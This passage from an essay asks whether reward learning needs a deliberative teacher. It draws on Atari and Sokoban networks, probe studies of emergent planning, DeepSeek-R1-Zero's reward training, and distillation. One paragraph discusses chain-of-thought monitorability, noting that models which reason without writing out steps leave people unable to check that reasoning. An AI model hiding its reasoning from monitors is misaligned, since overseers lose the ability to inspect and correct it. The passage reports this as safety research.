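| TD-Gammon, raw board | wins and losses | 200,000 games | the rules, one move ahead |
| Deep Q-network (2015) | points | 200 million frames per game | nothing |
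| Network of Guo and colleagues | the planner's choices | 800 games per game title | the game's complete internal state |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | the search's recommendations, and wins and losses | 4.9 million games | the rules of Go |

The 800 games in the third row don't include the large amount of simulated play used to choose actions. At 10,000 sequences of up to 300 steps, a single decision could take three million simulated steps. Seventy such decisions could use more steps than the deep Q-network had frames in its whole training on a game. In a video game, this search requires only computing time, a few days in this case. An animal can't return the world to an earlier state and try again, so any search it does must rely on a model it has learned, including any errors in that model.

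Search helps most in games like Go and Hex, where the rules are exact and one bad move can lose the game. Training by reward alone works well when points arrive soon after the actions that earn them, as in many Atari games, but works poorly when points are rare. Lake and colleagues note that Frostbite awards points for each useful ice floe, and that without these points the network would have had to build a whole igloo by accident before it learned anything.

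A policy can be copied from a teacher that does not deliberate, as in the model of Greenstreet's mice. Engineers can train a robot controller by reward inside a simulator, where it has access to facts that a real robot cannot sense directly, such as exactly how slippery the ground is. They can then train a second controller to match the first one's movements using only cameras and joint sensors. The first controller is a teacher in the full sense, since it provides a target for every situation. But if it only reacts to the simulator's data, no deliberation has taken place anywhere in the process.

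### A planner that nobody programmed

The code shows whether a program contained a planner at the start of training, but a network can change a lot as it learns. Researchers have studied this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban by reward, with no model of the game and no search. Their main network keeps an internal state between moves and updates it three times before each move. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of puzzles it had never seen. A network with a built-in component for imagining future moves solved 84%, and an ordinary network with no internal state solved 92%.

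The main network also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles when Guez's team made it stand still for a few steps before it started. It received no new information during those steps, so the improvement must have come from further computation. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, but they were judging by behaviour, and a network could also improve this way if it had learned some other process that needs several updates to settle.

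Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same type. They first trained *linear probes*, simple formulas for predicting a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate than similar formulas given only the board, which suggests that the information was already present in the network rather than computed by the probes.

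Together, the predictions for all the squares usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. They also changed as one would expect in a search. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate, as they should if it was improving a plan.

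A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush's team then altered the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. They took the patterns that the probes had learned and added them to the network's activity, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as chosen. Depending on the layer they altered, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases. When they added random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 28% to 34%. Altering the plan for a box's route in the same way worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. The plans therefore affected what the network did.

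The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples like the blocked route. But the findings together are hard to explain without some form of lookahead. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network. They leave open whether networks in general learn to plan in ordinary environments.

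### Reward first, deliberation second

In Sokoban, training by reward produced a network that plans, whereas in the deliberation view a planner produces a fast policy. Bush's team examined the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and found that it benefited reliably from extra thinking time only once its plans could be decoded well with probes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in a similar network this benefit appeared within 70 million steps, then grew for hard puzzles and shrank for medium ones.

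The benefit of extra time may have shrunk because the network was learning to solve medium puzzles quickly without it. That would be a form of distillation within a single network, in which planning learned from reward trains faster responses. Or there may just have been fewer medium puzzles left that extra time could help solve. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether the network still forms and revises plans in puzzles it has learned to solve at once.

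The network that learned Sokoban, a complicated game, from reward ended up planning, and its planning routine is stored in weights that nobody's reasoning produced. If building anything complicated takes deliberation, it is hard to see how reward could have built this routine. A defender of the deliberation view could reply that perhaps reward builds only simple cached policies, and that any policy that looks complicated is really a planner. Some of the network's behaviour does fit this description, but the reply changes the original claim, which was supposed to explain where stored policies come from.

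A long search can still solve more of the hardest puzzles. The best reward-trained network that Guez's team tried solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes. A specialised tree search, guided by a smaller reward-trained network, solved 94% but took ten hours.

### Caching, goals and human learners

The deep Q-network comes closest to a pure cached policy. Its values estimate how many points an action will bring but don't record where the points come from. Lake and colleagues suggest new goals for Frostbite, such as catching as many fish as possible or losing as quickly as possible. A person could switch to any of these immediately, while the network would need retraining. Because of how it stores values, it would fail a devaluation test, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

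TD-Gammon's network gave separate estimates for ordinary wins and for *gammons*, which count double. If a tournament stopped awarding the extra points for gammons, the program could weigh the same estimates differently and change its moves immediately, although the estimates would still be based on the old style of play for the rest of the game. By the standards of conditioning research, this would make it partly goal-directed. It learned from reward and had no planner to copy beyond its own one-move lookahead, so a learner can pass the devaluation test without having had a deliberative teacher.

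By contrast, the Sokoban network plans how to get boxes onto targets, but nothing in its input could indicate that a target had become worthless, so it would go on filling that target. The rats with prelimbic damage might also have been planning toward a fixed goal, and devaluation wouldn't have revealed it. The comparison is limited because appetite did affect how often those rats approached the food tray. Still, a different test, such as whether extra time to choose improves a rat's decision, would help rule out this kind of planning.

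It is easier to show that reward produced the learning in these networks than in any animal, because the deep Q-network and the Sokoban network started with random weights and the rewards were the only outside signal about which actions were good. The people who set the rewards had thought about the games, however. In Sokoban, the player gets 10 points for finishing a puzzle, one point for each box that reaches a target, and a penalty for pushing one off. The points for individual boxes give the network some information about how to make progress, but not about which way to move, which a deliberative teacher would have to supply. They can even mislead the network by rewarding it for pushing a box onto the wrong target.

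So reward can build complicated policies without a teacher that works out the right action. For machines, that refutes the universal claim even if simple policies are exempted, but it doesn't settle how people acquire their policies. Nobody spends 924 hours learning an Atari game, and people who play Frostbite seem to understand its aim within minutes. Lake and colleagues grant that the comparison is uneven, because an adult brings years of experience with objects, goals and other games, while the network starts from nothing. Some of that earlier experience may itself have been slow learning from reward, and observing someone play a video game for an hour can't show whether it was.

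## Language models trained by reward on their answers

Unlike the Atari networks, a language model has already learned a great deal before it starts to learn from reward. Its developers first train it to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and a model that has had no further training is a *base model*. The model can therefore already write sentences and solve some problems when training by reward begins.

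### Written reasoning and immediate answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use its own text as scratch paper. Researchers call the reasoning it writes before an answer a *chain of thought*. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) distinguishes models that respond directly from models that write out their reasoning, and compares the two to intuition and deliberation in people.

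A language model comes closest to deliberating when it writes out its reasoning before answering. It can try a method, see where it leads and abandon it, although solving an equation isn't literally predicting what an action will lead to. Answering immediately is most like using a cached policy, but a network may still do some unseen reasoning between input and output, as the Sokoban network did.

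Even a model that reasons in writing depends on a stored policy, because its weights determine which token it is likely to write next. Working things out is something like a habit for the model, as long division is for someone who has practised it for years.

### A model rewarded for correct answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether reward alone could improve this habit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and a version of the paper later appeared in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a base model that had 671 billion parameters and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They briefly instructed it to reason first and then answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and, separately, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required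 format. At this stage, they did not give it worked solutions or grade its reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training program compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A is the answer's *advantage*. The program made every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative, but limited how far the model could change at once. The term r − mean is a reward prediction error, with the group's average reward as the expected reward.

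Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, so that only correctness matters:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reinforce | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to discourage |

The rule strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, and the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. The rule also gives every token in an answer the same credit, so if the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the rule reinforces the mistake too, which a teacher who deliberated would not do.

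Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model squared both sides of an equation twice, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back to the beginning.

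When DeepSeek's team doubled the maximum length of an answer late in training, both the length of the answers and the scores jumped. This suggests that the earlier limit had kept scores down, and that longer reasoning helped raise them rather than just increasing alongside them. Direct reinforcement had strengthened the model's deliberation, much as it had produced planning in the Sokoban network.

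The researchers also tried a method inspired by AlphaGo. They divided answers into parts, searched among possible continuations, and trained the model on what the search found. They couldn't make this work at scale, because text has far more possible continuations than chess and it was hard to train the program to judge unfinished reasoning. They don't rule the method out, but in this case training by reward worked better than training on search results.

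### Copying a larger model's reasoning

DeepSeek's team then compared reward with copying on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. They trained one version by reward for more than 10,000 steps. They trained the other, without rewards, to copy about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger models. About 600,000 of these were solutions with written reasoning, which the team had filtered to keep only those with correct answers.

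| Score (%) | Trained by reward | Trained by copying |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The small model did better on every test when it copied the teacher than when it learned through extensive trial and error, and the gap was wide on the contest problems and programming. But the teacher was about 20 times as large and had learned much of its reasoning from reward. The comparison therefore covers two ways for a small model to catch up, and leaves out the training needed to produce the teacher.

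The copying also differs from the kind the deliberation view describes, because the smaller model learned to write out its own reasoning and so still had to deliberate about each new problem. A pupil who copies a teacher's method of long division still has to do the division. Training would have to remove the written steps to turn deliberation into a cached policy.

### Training models to skip the steps

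In 2024 Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta had a model answer questions by slow methods that involved intermediate text, then trained it on the final answers alone. The model got better at answering several kinds of question immediately, but the method failed on mathematics problems that needed a chain of thought.

*NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes training a student model either on only the final answers of a teacher that reasons, or on mixtures in which some examples keep the reasoning. An instruction then determines whether the student thinks first or answers directly. *System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025) moves the easier steps inside the network, using shortcuts through its layers, and spends more computation on the harder ones. On difficult reasoning datasets, including one of grade-school mathematics, it performed about as well as training a model to write out all its reasoning, while producing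 91% fewer tokens.

These methods do what the deliberation view says brains do, but it is less certain that they produce a cached policy. A model might answer "17 × 24" at once because it has stored 408, or because its layers carry out the multiplication. If it gets products right that it has never seen, it can't have stored them all. Researchers test these models on new problems, so a model that does well without writing out steps must be working something out on the spot. The training has then hidden or shortened the deliberation rather than replaced it.

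Distillation is one way for models to get better at answering without written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that this ability also improves as the base model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects further evidence that lower perplexity is strongly correlated with better answers without written reasoning.

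Both works address safety, because people can't check reasoning that a model doesn't write down. They also suggest that much of a model's ability to answer at once comes from pretraining, before anyone trains it to reason at length. Base models that predict better may differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show that better prediction is the cause.

Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a network's architecture improve its reasoning when it doesn't write out its steps. One possible change is to run the same layers several times before producing each token, which gives the network more time to compute. If that helps, the "immediate" answer depends partly on hidden deliberation.

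### The teacher in the text

If pretraining supplies so much, R1-Zero may have learned from human deliberation after all. People wrote most of the text it trained on, and many of them had thought about what they were writing. A textbook solution records the result of their thinking, and an online discussion may also include the false starts.

The mathematics strengthens this objection. The distillation loss was −Σ p\*(a) log π(a), where p\* is the teacher's recommendation. Pretraining reduces the same loss, with p\* equal to 1 for the token the writer put next and 0 for all others. In form, pretraining is distillation with millions of human teachers. Many of them were not deliberating when they wrote, but those who explained how to solve equations probably were.

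DeepSeek's team acknowledges that the base model had already been trained on a large amount of written reasoning, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions, some of which were then rewarded. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, although the team says it didn't include them deliberately.

To check whether R1-Zero had merely picked up its methods from another reasoning model, the researchers used reward to train a smaller model, Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024. OpenAI released o1, which the researchers call the first reasoning model, a month later. After training, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 contest. The version that its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 7.9% and 4.6%. This makes it unlikely that the model needed examples from systems like o1. But it had still trained on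 mathematics written by people, so the experiment doesn't rule out that it picked up its methods from them.

Two other results suggest that the human text mattered. In early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, reward training brought no meaningful improvement on AIME problems. Qwen2-Math-7B, which was no larger but specialised in mathematics, did improve. The experiments may have differed in other ways, but the results fit the idea that reward training depends on what a model has already learned from human text. R1-Zero also wrote "an aha moment" after "Wait, wait". Rewarding correct answers would not lead a model to invent that phrase, so it must have come from people.

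Reward changed how R1-Zero deliberated, even if the model had first learned to deliberate from people's writing. It occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, which few people would do in a written solution. In a test on a smaller model, the mixing increased as reward training continued. An extra reward for keeping to one language stopped this but made the model slightly worse at programming. R1-Zero also checked its work far more often at the end of training than at the start. DeepSeek's team point out that human solutions often leave out such checks, because writers tend to present the finished argument.

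### Whether reward adds abilities or selects them

Researchers disagree about how large that change can be. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reward. They gave each model up to k attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called *pass@k*.

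An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a test has two problems, and training by reward makes a model much better at the first but removes its slight chance of solving the second:

| | Chance of solving problem 1 per attempt | Chance of solving problem 2 per attempt | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
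| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these benchmarks, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 very hard problems that a base model had sometimes solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that reward makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas copying a stronger model can give it new ways of reasoning.

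This conclusion supports the deliberation view less than it seems to. Direct reinforcement always selects from what a learner already does. Thorndike's cats had to pull the loop by accident before escape could reward them for it, but they still learned from the reward. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has the ability only in a weak sense, since usually nobody is there to pick out the one correct answer. The result does challenge the idea that reward built the reasoning from nothing.

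Selection can also improve a learner greatly if each success makes further successes possible. TD-Gammon began with random weights and ended up close to the best human players. For a language model, suppose only one attempt in 10,000 at a problem succeeds. Only about one in 600 groups of 16 answers will then contain a correct one, so reward will seldom have anything to reinforce. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to one in 100, about 15% of groups will contain a correct answer and learning can begin. The order and difficulty of the training problems may therefore determine whether reward training goes beyond the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when the training follows a *curriculum*, a planned sequence of problems.

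Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the methods of the time, and suggest that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. The mathematics models they tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most had been trained on fairly standard problems. Reasoning models now carry out research projects, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes in *An Alien Mind* (2026). The whole training process can therefore produce models that do far more than those Yue and colleagues tested, but pretraining has also improved, so it is unclear which stage is responsible. Pachocki describes the early work on reasoning as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models", which is closer to selecting abilities the models already had than to creating new ones.

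### Language models as a counterexample

Reward trained R1-Zero to write reasoning, and the resulting policy was cached in the sense that the model stored it. The model used this policy to work out answers it hadn't stored. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes reasons at excessive length about simple questions, which looks like a habit continuing where it no longer helps. But it mostly adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question, using fewer than 100 tokens for "1 + 1" and more than 18,000 for the hardest contest problems. These observations don't show whether the policy would persist if correct answers lost their value, which is what an outcome devaluation test would examine.

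R1-Zero is weak evidence that a policy can form without a deliberative teacher. Its reward training involved no teacher, but it had already learned in pretraining to imitate the writing of people who deliberated. Removing that influence would require pretraining a model on text without any human reasoning, and such a model would probably solve too few problems to learn from reward. The Atari and Sokoban networks are much better evidence because they started from random weights.

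There is very good evidence that the model learned from reward in the later stage of training. If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so writing an answer doesn't by itself make the model more likely to write it again. The experiments on patients and rats could seldom separate the effects of reward and repetition in this way. During this stage the model also received only the reward for its own attempt, never the correct solution.

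People learn mathematics in a broadly similar order, first reading or hearing other people's reasoning, then practising on problems and finding out whether they were right. But no student writes five million answers, and a student who gets a problem wrong can look for the mistake, while R1-Zero's training rule only made the whole answer less likely. Students also tend to answer slowly at first and get faster with practice on the same kind of problem, whereas R1-Zero's training made a model that could already answer quickly spend longer thinking.
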